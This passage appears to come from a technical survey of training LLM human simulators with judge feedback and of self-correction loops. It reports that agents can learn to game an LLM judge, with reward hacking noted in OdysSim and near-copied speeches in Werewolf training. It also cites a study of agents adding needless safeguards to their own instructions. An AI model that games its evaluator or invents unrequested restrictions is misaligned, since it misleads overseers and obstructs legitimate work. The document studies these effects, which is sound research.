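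Twenty-eight conversations is a small sample, and the difference in human goal scores between GPT-4 and the fully trained model isn't statistically significant. On a larger set of 140 conversations, which only GPT-4 scored, the trained model got 5.34 and GPT-4 got 5.92, so the near-tie was partly luck. The growth of the gap is more convincing because it appears at each stage, but it would be good to see it in a bigger sample.

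### Ditto's draft, critique and rewrite

SOTOPIA-π makes no use of the judge's reasons in training. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, consider this a waste. A score of 0.6, they point out, conveys almost nothing about why a simulated user was too polite, or how to fix it. They built Ditto to learn from the reasons as well. For each prompt $p$, training goes as follows:

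1. The backbone model writes a draft $r$.
2. The judge returns a score $s$ and a critique $\xi$, which goes through the dimensions one by one and suggests improvements.
3. The backbone model writes a refined response $r'$ from the prompt and the critique.
4. The judge scores $r'$ as well.
5. The backbone model trains on both responses, using both scores.

In a conversation task, a "response" is everything the agent does from the first turn to the last, which researchers call a rollout. The judge acts as verifier and reasoner, and the backbone model refines its own responses. The rewrites are therefore self-generated corrections, though another model's critique guides them. After training, the model works from the prompt alone, without critiques.

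Sun and colleagues show the judge's critiques for one SOTOPIA task at two points in training. The agent has to sell something for at least $17.30 to a buyer called Samuel, who has offered $14 and $16. At the first step, the agent refuses him rudely. The judge gives it 1 out of 10 for its goal and recommends looking for a deal structure that would bring Samuel up to $17.30. By step 100, the agent proposes $15 plus a bonus scheme. Samuel still doesn't buy, but the goal score has risen to 3, and the judge now objects to convoluted and "theatrical" offers. The believability score is 7 both times.

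The critiques adapt to what the agent is doing wrong, as Sun and colleagues say, but they also push it towards increasingly elaborate bargaining. A real seller might well have said no and left. If a researcher wanted to know how often small sales fall through, the first agent could be the better simulation.

### Group-relative advantage

Ditto trains with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that became popular for training models on mathematics. PPO, the algorithm in GenSim, usually needs a second network that predicts what score to expect. GRPO instead has the model answer the same prompt several times and compares each score with the average of the group. The result is the response's advantage:

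$$A_i = \frac{s_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of response $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The group contains only drafts in plain GRPO, but Ditto adds their rewrites to it.

In the example of Marek, the unemployed welder, and the badly paid welding job, suppose the model writes two drafts, which score 3 and 5. The rewrite of the first draft scores 8, and the rewrite of the second scores 4, lower than its draft. The four scores have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 1.87.

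| Response | Score | Weight in SFT on rewrites | Advantage in Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 3 | 0 | −1.07 |
| First rewrite | 8 | 1 | 1.60 |
| Second draft | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Second rewrite | 4 | 1 | −0.53 |

SFT would train the model to imitate both rewrites equally, and DPO would train it to prefer both to their drafts. Ditto makes the second rewrite less likely because that rewrite's own score is below average, a check that VR²T lacks.

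The advantage enters the loss token by token. For a response with tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ and advantage $A$, the loss is

$$-\sum_t \min\big(\rho_t A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid p, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid p, y_{<t})}$$

$\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model just before the update, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before $y_t$. The ratio $\rho_t$ is the factor by which the update has changed that token's probability. The clip function keeps this ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and the advantage is positive, raising a token's probability by more than 20% in one update doesn't increase the objective any further.

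At the start of an update, every ratio is 1, so each response's gradient is its SFT gradient multiplied by its advantage. SFT on rewrites is the special case where every rewrite has an advantage of 1 and every draft has an advantage of 0.

The probabilities in $\rho_t$ depend on $p$ but not on $\xi$, even for the rewrites. The model wrote each rewrite with the critique in its prompt, and training makes that text more likely without the critique, which is how the advice gets into the weights. Ditto adds a second GRPO loss, which compares the rewrites only with each other and keeps the critique in the prompt. In the example, the rewrites' scores of 8 and 4 would give advantages of 1 and −1. This loss trains the model to refine better, so that it can learn more from later rewrites.

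Two features of this set-up could cause trouble over a long run. First, dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the differences between scores, so scores of 5.0, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.1 give advantages of −1, −1, 1 and 1. If a judge slightly prefers longer replies and the responses are otherwise equally good, that preference alone sets the direction of training. Second, the loss, as Sun and colleagues write it, has no penalty for moving away from the original model, and clipping limits only the individual updates, not the total change.

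### Results on ten tasks

Sun and colleagues also assembled SOUL, a benchmark of ten tasks in six categories of human simulation, with training data for each. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter model, for around 100 steps. They used the small model GPT-5-nano as the judge, except in CoSER, where they used the stronger GPT-5.4.

| Task | What the model has to do | Main way of scoring | Base | Plain GRPO | Ditto |
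|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FanToM | Track who knows what in a group conversation | Answer key | 0.780 | 0.940 | 0.950 |
| HiToM | Track beliefs about other people's beliefs | Answer key | 0.580 | 0.770 | 0.780 |
| ToMi | Answer questions about false beliefs | Answer key | 0.680 | 0.820 | 0.930 |
| CoSER | Play characters from novels | Judge | 0.435 | 0.541 | 0.512 |
| LifeChoices | Predict a character's decision | Answer key | 0.670 | 0.690 | 0.800 |
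| Sotopia | Pursue a private goal in conversation | Judge | 0.277 | 0.423 | 0.470 |
| Mistakes | Pick the wrong answer that a given misconception leads to | Answer key | 0.460 | 0.580 | 0.560 |
| MirrorBench | Write a chatbot user's side of a conversation | Judge and word statistics | 0.547 | 0.683 | 0.713 |
| UserLLM | Write a chatbot user's next message | Several measures, one from a judge | 0.469 | 0.863 | 0.930 |
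| TwinVoice | Pick the reply that fits a person's style | Answer key | 0.430 | 0.470 | 0.610 |
| Average | | | 0.533 | 0.678 | 0.726 |

Ditto's average score is 36% higher than the base model's. It is also higher than the 0.663 of the much larger GPT-5.4, which Ditto outperforms on six tasks. Plain GRPO accounts for three quarters of the gain over the base model, and the critiques and rewrites add the remaining 0.048. Some of that 0.048 could come from extra samples, because Ditto generates and scores twice as many responses as plain GRPO if both begin with the same number of drafts.

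Plain GRPO does better than Ditto on CoSER and Mistakes. Sun and colleagues tested on samples of 100 items, so the two-question difference on Mistakes is probably noise, as are Ditto's tiny leads on FanToM and HiToM. The CoSER result is more interesting because the task is open-ended role play, where a critique should help most. The CoSER judge compares the model's dialogue with the novel's and looks for flaws. In an example from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4o turned the sardonic Mr Bennet into a warm and supportive father and got 34.5 out of 100 for fidelity to the character. Advice on how to do better in a conversation might encourage the same softening, though nobody has tested this.

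Ditto's lead over plain GRPO is larger on the six tasks with an answer key, where it averages 0.772 against 0.712, than on the other four, where it averages 0.656 against 0.628. Higher scores on multiple-choice questions can't come from pleasing a judge, so at least part of the improvement from the critiques is real. But these six tasks mostly test whether a model can work out what someone believes or would choose. An agent in a social simulation has to act, and the evidence on how well models do that comes mainly from judges.

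### Ditto against SFT and self-distillation

Sun and colleagues compared several ways of learning from critiques on the Sotopia task. The method most similar to VR²T's SFT mode, a version of Experiential RL that keeps only successful rewrites and trains on them by supervised fine-tuning, did worse than Ditto. Sun and colleagues suspect that a noisy judge makes the training unstable when scores aren't normalized. This result should worry users of VR²T's SFT mode, which doesn't even filter the rewrites.

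Self-distillation methods did worse still. The model writes a response without seeing the critique, and training moves its token probabilities towards those it would assign if it saw the critique. Used alone, self-distillation made scores collapse on most dimensions. Combining it with GRPO helped, but not enough to match Ditto.

Leaving out the second loss, which trains the model to use critiques, also hurt performance, which improved early on and then levelled off. The rewrites' lead over the drafts grew at first and later shrank, whereas with the full method it kept growing.

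All these comparisons come from one task with one judge, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

### Keeping secrets

On Sotopia, plain GRPO made the model worse at keeping its character's secrets as training went on. Ditto largely avoided this. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the form of the feedback. Plain GRPO combines all the dimensions into one score, so a leak that helps the agent reach its goal may not lower that score. A critique can point out the leak so that the rewrite can leave it out.

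This is plausible, and the finding is useful if it holds up, but it concerns the secret dimension, on which judges have done worst. In the original SOTOPIA study, GPT-4's scores on that dimension had a correlation of only 0.22 with human scores, and nobody has published the equivalent figure for GPT-5-nano.

A good secret score may also just mean that the agent said little. The self-distillation methods that collapsed on most other dimensions still did well on this one. Wang, Yu and colleagues saw something similar when they asked agents to mention a secret without revealing that it was their own. Their behaviour-cloned model usually didn't mention the secret at all. Reading a few dozen of Ditto's conversations would show whether it protects secrets while still talking freely.

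### Does Ditto escape the judge problem?

Sun and colleagues don't claim that it does. The first limitation they list is their reliance on LLM judges in place of people. They write that averaging over several judges reduces random error but leaves any bias the judges share, and they propose human feedback as future work. They report no human evaluation of Ditto.

The Ditto paper argues that its model isn't merely copying its judge, GPT-5-nano, because it beats the judge on every task. The paper's results show one exception, Mistakes, where GPT-5-nano scores 0.580 and Ditto 0.560. The argument is sound against mere copying, but a model can outperform its judge at a task and still have learned behaviour that the judge overrates.

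They also collect earlier studies in which people checked the judges for CoSER, SOTOPIA and MirrorBench. The SOTOPIA study checked GPT-4's judgments of models that hadn't trained on its scores. In SOTOPIA-π, the judge's correlation with people fell from 0.76 to 0.58 after the model trained on GPT-4's scores, so a check made before training is limited evidence that the judge will be reliable afterwards.

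The Sotopia result closely resembles the one that GPT-4 misjudged in 2024. GPT-5-nano gives Ditto 0.470 and GPT-5.4 only 0.300. By these scores, Ditto, with 8 billion parameters, appears to be far better at social interaction than one of the strongest models of its time. But GPT-5-nano was also the judge during Ditto's training. Ditto may be that good at these tasks, since it practised them and GPT-5.4 didn't. Without human scores, there is no way to tell how much of the lead people would see.

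Written critiques might even make the problem worse. A model that learns from scores has to discover what the judge rewards by trial and error, whereas a critique can state it directly. One of the critiques in the Samuel example begins, "Relationship scoring here rewards warmth, trust, and clarity", then describes what would earn a 4 or a 5. That is good advice for getting a high score from this judge, but whether it makes the seller more like a person depends on how good the rubric is.

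The best human evidence on reinforcement learning in SOTOPIA comes from an earlier method. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, also used GRPO, with rewards from a model that had learned to predict GPT-4o's ratings of single utterances. They compared three ways of training the same 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training | GPT-4o's goal score | Human goal score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
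| SOTOPIA-π's method | 6.84 | 5.41 | 0.674 |
| Reinforcement learning on the goal score only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 0.754 |
| Sotopia-RL (goal, relationship and knowledge) | 7.81 | 5.89 | 0.866 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that their model isn't exploiting its judge, since people ranked the three methods in the same order as GPT-4o and the improvement held up with five different judges and five different conversation partners. But the last step, from the goal score alone to all three dimensions, added 0.60 points by GPT-4o's scores and 0.09 by people's. The correlation between the two sets of scores also rose, so GPT-4o ranked individual conversations more accurately while overrating them more. This is less alarming than the result in SOTOPIA-π, where the correlation fell, but it still makes the judge a poor guide to how much a model has improved.

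Scoring results with a different judge model is a weaker test than asking people to rate them. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) found that its SOTOPIA results were unchanged with judges from two other model families, but treats this only as supplementary evidence because nobody had validated those judges against human ratings.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), who include several of Ditto's creators, report in *OdysSim* that reinforcement learning from an LLM judge produces patterns of reward hacking, meaning behaviour that raises the score without being what the score should measure. Using detectors for these patterns during training can reduce them. This makes it more likely that some of Ditto's gains on judged tasks are inflated, though it does not show by how much.

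In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026), three of whom helped create Ditto, removed the judge from training. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on hidden-role games such as Werewolves, where the rules decide who wins. The model's win rate against a much larger model rose from 57% to 81% on the games it practised, and from 40% to 54% on three it hadn't seen. With further training, its win rate reached 86% on the practised games but fell back to 45% on the others, so basing the reward on the game's rules instead of a judge's opinion didn't prevent overfitting.

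They used LLM judges only for evaluation. During training, goal scores rose but believability fell, and the judges' explanations pointed to the cause. The agents had begun to repeat other players' speeches almost word for word, which helped them coordinate votes or blend in. Simple text matching confirmed this, with near-copies rising from 19% of speeches to 52% before falling again. Training did not reward the model for hiding the copying from these judges, because their scores were not used in training. A user of Ditto or VR²T could get some of the same benefit by keeping one judge, with a different rubric, out of the training loop.

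## How repeated correction spoils right answers

Because VR²T trains on every rewrite, it matters how often revision makes a good response worse. Experiments that rewrite responses without changing the weights can measure this. Most use questions with known answers, so researchers can count how many answers a revision fixes and how many it spoils.

### Two results from 2023

The best-known loop of this kind is Self-Refine, which Madaan and colleagues published in 2023. One model writes a draft, then comments on it and rewrites it, and can repeat this several times. It did well on tasks such as writing dialogue, where quality is a matter of preference. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put its average gain across tasks at 20%, but note that it gained little on mathematics.

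Later in 2023, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 review its own answers to 200 maths word problems from the GSM8K benchmark, with no outside feedback. It got 191 right at first and 183 after one review. Reitich (2026) works out in *Correction and Corruption* that GPT-4 must have spoiled between 8 and 17 right answers, since it had only nine wrong ones to fix and ended with eight fewer right answers. In a second test, GPT-4 revised only the answers that an answer key had marked wrong, and it fixed four of the nine. In their survey, Kamoi and colleagues similarly found that prompted models hadn't managed to correct themselves on general tasks, though correction worked well with reliable outside feedback.

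### The fix-and-spoil model

A simple model explains how revision can help in one case and hurt in another. Let $a(t)$ be the share of right answers after $t$ rounds. In each round, revision spoils a fraction $c$ of the right answers and fixes a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones, so

$$a(t+1) = a(t)(1-c) + (1-a(t))f$$

Suppose a round of correction fixes 20% of wrong answers ($f = 0.20$) and spoils 10% of right ones ($c = 0.10$). A model that starts at 80% accuracy keeps 72 points and gains 4, so it falls to 76%. A model that starts at 40% keeps 36 and gains 12, so it rises to 48%.

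Accuracy stops changing when the two flows are equal, $ac = (1-a)f$, which gives the limit

$$a^* = \frac{f}{f+c}$$

Here the limit $a^*$ is about 67%. Subtracting $a^*$ from both sides of the first equation gives $a(t+1) - a^* = (1-c-f)(a(t) - a^*)$, so the distance to the limit shrinks by 30% each round. After five rounds the two models are at 69% and 62%.

Revision therefore helps only a model that starts below the limit, which is the same as saying that $f/c$ is greater than $a/(1-a)$. Reitich points out that this requirement rises steeply with accuracy. The fix rate must be more than 3 times the spoil rate at 75% accuracy, and more than 19 times at 95%. GPT-4 started at 95.5% in Huang and colleagues' test, where the required ratio is about 21, so a spoil rate of 4% or 5% was enough to cause a loss.

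When a loop trains on its rewrites, the numbers of answers fixed and spoiled matter more than the net change. If 1,000 answers at 80% accuracy go through the revision above, it fixes 40 and spoils 80. DPO would then get 40 pairs that favour a right answer over a wrong one and 80 that do the reverse.

VR²T's threshold limits this damage. In the earlier example, the verifier flags 80% of bad responses and 10% of acceptable ones. If the refiner fixes half of the bad responses it receives and spoils 30% of the acceptable ones, then $f = 0.40$ and $c = 0.03$, and the limit is 93%. If the same refiner rewrote everything, the limit would be about 63%. Even with the verifier, if 100 of 1,000 responses were bad, the refiner would fix 40 and spoil 27 acceptable ones. A further check on the rewrites could remove many of those 27.

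### Does the model fit?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive the same equation and test it. For some combinations of eight models and eight datasets, they estimated the two rates from a single revision, predicted the next few rounds, and compared the predictions with five actual rounds. The predicted curves came close to the real ones. In a more demanding test, they artificially set Llama3-8B's starting accuracy at levels from 0% to 100%, and it ended at the same accuracy each time, as the equation predicts. When they asked "Are you sure?", accuracy on GSM8K fell towards a limit below its starting point.

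Their design made constant rates more likely, because each revision started from only the latest answer. The rates also depend on the mix of questions. Reitich gave one model another model's worked solutions to arithmetic problems of five levels of complexity. A single pair of rates predicted accuracy on new problems with an average error of 0.8 percentage points when the mix stayed the same, but 7.1 points when all the problems came from one level. Using separate rates for each level reduced the 7.1-point error to 3.8. A spoil rate measured in a simulated job market may therefore not hold in a simulated classroom.

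Reitich also shows that the effect of help depends heavily on which model supplies it. Llama 3.2's solutions raised Mistral's accuracy from 34.6% to 85.2%. Mistral's solutions lowered Llama 3.2's accuracy from 83.8% to 67.4%, spoiling 114 right answers and fixing only 32. A simulator whose refiner is weaker than its backbone model could have the same problem.

Liu and Meng reach the same break-even condition in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* and propose it as a rule for when to keep revising. The rule is sensible, but applying it requires an answer key for at least a sample of responses.

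### How often revision spoils a right answer

Zhang measured the effect of a single revision in 82 combinations of model and task, and accuracy fell in 39 of them. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found more favourable results with newer models and tasks on which they expected revision to work. The table shows fix and spoil rates calculated from some of their results and some from Wan and colleagues. The last column shows where accuracy would settle if those rates stayed the same.

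| Model and task | Right at first | Fix rate | Spoil rate | Right after one revision | Limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 43.0% | 65% | Zhang |
| Llama-3.1-70B, yes/no questions about a passage | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 88.2% | 87% | Zhang |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic formulas (SAT) | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% | 100% | Stav and colleagues |
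| Claude Haiku 4.5, hard multiple choice (BBEH) | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% | 34% | Stav and colleagues |
| o3-mini, Game of 24 | 86.7% | 85% | 13% | 86.7% | 87% | Wan and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1, Game of 24 | 84.7% | 33% | 45% | 52.0% | 43% | Wan and colleagues |

The two Llama models fixed the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller model spoiled right answers more than three times as often as the larger one, but still gained 25.5 points because it had so few right answers to spoil. The larger model lost 1.1 points. Zhang warns that the surviving records are incomplete, so these rows are better used as illustrations than as precise measurements.

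Revision spoiled more than a third of Haiku's right answers on BBEH (BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks) and fixed almost as many wrong ones, so accuracy hardly moved. Some of these changes were probably luck, since a model that guessed right the first time may guess wrong the second. The same model spoiled no right answers on SAT, where the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula, and a proposed solution is easy to check. Across BBEH's sub-tasks, revision also tended to help more where LLM judges rated the answers as easier to verify.

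Most decisions by simulated agents are hard to check in this way. The task most like these decisions in Stav and colleagues' study is Codenames, a game in which a player gives a one-word clue to several target words. Many clues are reasonable, and no single one is the right answer. Haiku replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved, but Stav and colleagues suggest treating a very high revision rate as a warning. That warning wouldn't be useful for VR²T's refiner, because it rewrites every response it receives.

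The wording of the instruction also affects how much accuracy falls. Zhang tried five instructions with 11 models on the yes/no questions, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check did the least harm. When instructions pushed harder for a change, the additional right answers that models spoiled outnumbered the additional wrong answers they fixed. A reasoner that has to explain a low score puts similar pressure on the refiner to change the answer.

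Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, are more optimistic. Their benchmark, CorrectBench, compares correction methods on about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. Averaged over several models, Self-Refine raised accuracy on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, from 18.6% to 40.7%. But the starting score is below the 25% or so expected from random guessing, since GPQA normally offers four options. Some of the gain may therefore come from models that failed to give a usable answer at first.

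On GSM8K, Self-Refine added 5.3 points, slightly less than the 5.5 from simply asking for step-by-step reasoning. Reflexion, in which the model keeps written notes on its failures, lowered the GSM8K score by 18.8 points without its external tools and raised it by 3.4 with them. CorrectBench's main results are net changes, so they don't show how many right answers each method spoiled.

### Five rounds with open and multiple-choice answers

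Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) studied repeated revision in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*. They took questions from DisambiguationQA, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and TinyTruthfulQA, which asks about things people often get wrong. The questions had multiple-choice and open-ended versions. Six models, from the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered them and then reviewed their previous responses for up to five rounds. The researchers scored the multiple-choice answers by text matching and used language models to grade the open-ended ones.

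With open answers, accuracy rose quickly in the first round or two and then levelled off or fell. Early changes often improved answers, but later ones increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones. With multiple choice, accuracy rose more slowly, and the models kept most of their answers, both right and wrong. Bigger models and step-by-step prompts helped somewhat, especially on DisambiguationQA, but neither produced steady improvement over the rounds.

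Rahmani and colleagues attribute the later losses to semantic drift, in which successive revisions move away from the question. They attribute the stuck choices to "logit inertia". Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and if the right option starts with a low score, reviewing the answer rarely raises it enough for the model to choose that option. Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is indirect, because the experiment counted changes in graded answers.

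Part of the pattern would appear even without drift. In the earlier example, the model that starts at 40% fixes 12% of all answers in its first round and spoils 4%. As it approaches its limit, both figures approach 6.7%, even though the rates $f$ and $c$ stay constant, because there are fewer wrong answers left to fix and more right ones to spoil. A fall in accuracy after an early rise needs another explanation, because with those constant rates accuracy can't pass its limit and come back. The cause could be drift, or a dataset that mixes questions that revision fixes quickly with questions that it spoils slowly.

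Haiku's results on BBEH show that inertia isn't a general feature of multiple choice either. Stav and colleagues had their models write a critique before revising, whereas Rahmani and colleagues only asked for a review. Perhaps writing a critique makes a model more likely to change its answer, whether right or wrong. If so, VR²T's reasoner would make the refiner better at fixing wrong answers but also more likely to spoil right ones.

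*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* tested repeated program repair with GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first repair attempt brought 53% of the total improvement. Of the runs that never recovered, between 38% and 49% produced the same wrong program for ten attempts. A failed program was 36 times as likely to recover if another first attempt at the same task had passed. This fits the idea of sharpening, since revision mostly led to solutions that the model could already find.

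A simulated agent such as Marek, the unemployed welder, chooses whether to accept a job and may also write a letter to the employer. If these results carry over to simulation, repeated review might fail to correct a bad decision while making the letter less true to his character. YuLan-OneSim rewrites a response only once before training, and the first revision tends to help most. But the next round's drafts come from a model trained on those rewrites, so changes can still build up across rounds.

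### Overshoot and oscillation

*CyberCorrect* treats self-correction as a control problem, like keeping a room at a steady temperature. GPT-4 revised its answers to 440 reasoning tasks for up to three rounds. A task counted as overshooting if its estimated error score rose by more than 0.1 in any round. It counted as oscillating if the answer changed in one round and changed back in the next.

| Method | Final accuracy | Overshoot | Oscillation |
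|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reconsider | 61.2% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Self-Refine | 70.3% | 18.3% | 11.2% |
| Chain-of-Verification (answering check questions) | 73.6% | 13.9% | 8.4% |
| CyberCorrect | 79.8% | 8.2% | 3.6% |

CyberCorrect identifies the type of error before asking for a repair and goes back to the previous version if the error score rises too much. Without the component that decides when to stop, its overshoot rate rose to 17.5%.

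The overshoot figures are less reliable than they look. They are based on an error score that CyberCorrect is designed to reduce, not on a count of right answers that became wrong. The score combines agreement among five sampled answers, the model's stated confidence, and its own check of each reasoning step. Oscillation is easier to trust because it depends only on the answers. Extra sampling may also explain much of the gain in accuracy, since a majority vote among five answers reached 67.5% without any revision.

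If a refiner oscillated, changing Marek's acceptance to a refusal in one round and back in the next, DPO would get two pairs with opposite preferences. At best these would cancel out, and the model would learn only from incidental changes such as greater length.

### When one model both writes and judges

When the same model writes the revisions and judges them in place of an answer key, the spoil rate is hard to measure. A model seldom makes a change that it would score lower, so it scores many of its spoiled responses as fixes. The measured $c$ is then close to zero and the measured limit close to 100%, however poor the rewrites are.

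In 2024, Jane Pan and colleagues had one language model repeatedly edit essays and score the results. The scores rose without a matching improvement in human ratings. In SOTOPIA-π, the gap between the judge's scores and human ratings widened after training, but here repeated editing alone widened it. Self-Refine's gains on preference tasks therefore call for caution wherever a language model, not a person, chose the better version.

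Models also have trouble recognising their own best work, even when an exact answer exists. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, GPT-5.4-mini wrote eight solutions to each of 86 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. At least one solution was right for 54.7% of the problems, but the model picked a right one for only 41.9%. Judging which of eight replies best suits a taciturn welder is probably harder, and there is no answer key.

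### Models trained to reason

Huang and colleagues tested models that had no special training in long reasoning. Newer reasoning models work through a problem at length and often check their work before answering, so they might revise better or have less left to fix. The Decoder reports that in a study called RealCritic, OpenAI's o1-mini usually improved after criticising its own answers, while most of the other models got worse.

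With Self-Refine, o3-mini made no net progress on Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, and DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 84.7% to 52.0%. DeepSeek-R1 improved on the 2025 AIME from 63.3% to 70.0%, a difference of only two problems. Tie and colleagues found little change for DeepSeek-V3, which they class as a reasoning model, and gains on most datasets for QwQ, another reasoning model.

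Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model in Stav and colleagues' tests, improved from 80.9% to 82.3% accuracy on BBEH's open-ended questions and turned only 0.4% of all answers from right to wrong. So a strong model can have a low spoil rate without outside feedback, but it also has fewer wrong answers to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make deeper errors that are harder to correct. If so, the fix rate falls as the break-even ratio rises.

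Wan and colleagues propose a different kind of revision that may avoid some of the damage. The model first restates the task, listing its variables and constraints, and then writes a new answer guided by that list. DeepSeek-R1 reached 85.7% on Game of 24 this way, against 52.0% with Self-Refine, although it still spoiled about as many answers as it fixed. For a simulated agent, the refiner could list the facts in Marek's profile and the terms of the job offer before rewriting his response. This would take little effort to try, and a person could check the list against the prompt far more easily than they could judge the rewrite.

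## Accepting only real improvements with Refine-n-Judge and STV

VR²T scores the draft but never the rewrite, and a second check would change the fix-and-spoil arithmetic a good deal. In the earlier example, revision fixes 20% of wrong answers ($f = 0.20$) and spoils 10% of right ones ($c = 0.10$), so accuracy settles at about 67%. Suppose an acceptance test compares each rewrite with its draft, keeps every real fix, and throws out four in five of the rewrites that spoil a right answer. Then $c$ falls to 0.02, and the limit rises to

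$$a^* = \frac{0.20}{0.20 + 0.02} \approx 91\%$$

A model that starts at 80% now improves to 82.4% in the first round instead of falling to 76%. The training data also improves, because out of 1,000 answers, the loop still fixes 40 but spoils only 16 instead of 80.

Real tests also reject some good rewrites. If the test accepts a share $u$ of the fixes and a share $v$ of the spoiled answers, the limit becomes $uf/(uf+vc)$. This depends on the test only through the ratio $u/v$, which measures how well the test separates fixes from spoiled answers. In this example, the limit is still 89% when the test rejects a fifth of the fixes. But a test that accepts half of the fixes and half of the spoiled answers leaves the limit at exactly 67% and only slows the loop down.

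Refine-n-Judge, from August 2025, adds a test of this kind after the rewrite. STV (self-trained verification), from May 2026, trains the verifier to judge drafts better.

### How Refine-n-Judge builds its chains

Cayir, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Refine-n-Judge*, have a single model, such as Llama 3.3-70B, do both the rewriting and the judging:

1. The model writes feedback on the current answer.
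2. It writes a new answer using the feedback.
3. It scores both answers for accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and relevance, and prefers the one with the higher total. The order of the two answers alternates, to reduce the bias towards one position.
4. If the new answer wins, it becomes the current answer and the process repeats, up to ten times. Otherwise the loop discards it and stops.

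This produces a chain of answers, each of which the judge preferred to the one before. Cayir and colleagues use only the last accepted answer, as an SFT target, though the chain could also supply DPO pairs. If the judge accepts two rewrites and rejects a third, the model trains on the second. If the judge rejects the first rewrite, the original answer stays in the training set, whereas VR²T leaves good responses out.

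Cayir and colleagues ran the loop on about 78,000 questions from TULU, a public collection of instructions and answers. Most chains contained only one or two rewrites. They then fine-tuned separate copies of two Llama models on the original and the refined answers. GPT-4 judged the copy trained on refined answers better in 61.6% of comparisons for the 8-billion-parameter model and 68.5% for the 70-billion-parameter one. The paper's headline figure of over 74% is higher than the detailed results show for any of the four judges. On MT-Bench, a chat benchmark that GPT-4-Turbo grades from 1 to 10, the smaller model got 6.3 with no fine-tuning, 6.9 with the original answers and 7.5 with the refined ones. The paper reports a 19% improvement, measured from 6.3, but the gain from refinement alone, measured from 6.9, is 9%.

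Llama 3.3-70B gave the refined-data models higher win rates than GPT-4, Gemini or Claude did, as one would expect if a judge favours text it wrote itself. All four judges favoured the refined-data models, but Cayir and colleagues report no human ratings, so nobody knows how much of the improvement people would notice. The best evidence that doesn't depend on a judge comes from a small task with an answer key, making acronyms from titles, where accuracy was 74.8% when the model answered in one go and 81.2% after the loop.

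### The judge near the stopping point

The acceptance test seems to matter when chains get long. Cayir and colleagues compared the loop with the same refiner without a judge. GPT-4 showed no clear preference after one or two rewrites, but with more rewrites it preferred the loop's output up to 72.5% of the time.

They also repeated each comparison ten times with the order shuffled. The judge always preferred the first rewrite to the original. Its agreement with its own earlier verdicts fell to 80% within four rewrites, and was close to 50% when it compared the last accepted answer with the rejected one. The decision to stop is therefore almost random. If a judge picks either of two equally good answers with equal probability, it will accept, on average, one more rewrite before the chain ends. This does little harm if the extra rewrites vary randomly, but if the refiner always changes answers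 in the same way, such as by making them more polite, each extra rewrite adds to the change.

In a simulation, the criteria would cause more trouble than the coin toss, because rewarding completeness and clarity would penalize an agent playing a taciturn welder. Cayir and colleagues suggest adding friendliness or chattiness to the criteria to make responses more engaging. That would work, but it would also make every agent chatty.

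Stricter rules can help when an edit leaves the score unchanged. *Phantom Guardrails* (2026) studies software agents that edit their own instructions and sometimes add a safeguard against a failure that never happened. It reports that a rule accepting any edit that doesn't lower the score admits such a safeguard the first time the agent proposes it and never removes it. If the agent proposes one with probability $q$ in each round, the chance that it is in place after $k$ rounds is $1-(1-q)^k$, or 67% for $q = 0.2$ and five rounds. A rule that required a real past failure for each new safeguard admitted none of the useless ones in 60 cases and still admitted the real fixes.

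A simulator could copy this rule by making the refiner cite the line of the prompt that the draft contradicts. If Marek accepted the driving job, the refiner could cite the line in his profile about having no licence. If he accepted a low wage, the refiner would have no such line to cite, so the draft would stand.

*Audited Reasoning Refinement* (Bhattacharyya, Riazi and Rooshenas, 2025) handles facts and style in separate stages. GPT-4o first corrects a model's reasoning about database diagrams, then polishes the prose. The loop keeps a polished version only if its factual score hasn't fallen and its style score has risen. For simulated people, it would probably be best to keep the correction stage and drop the polishing stage.

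### Why false rejections matter

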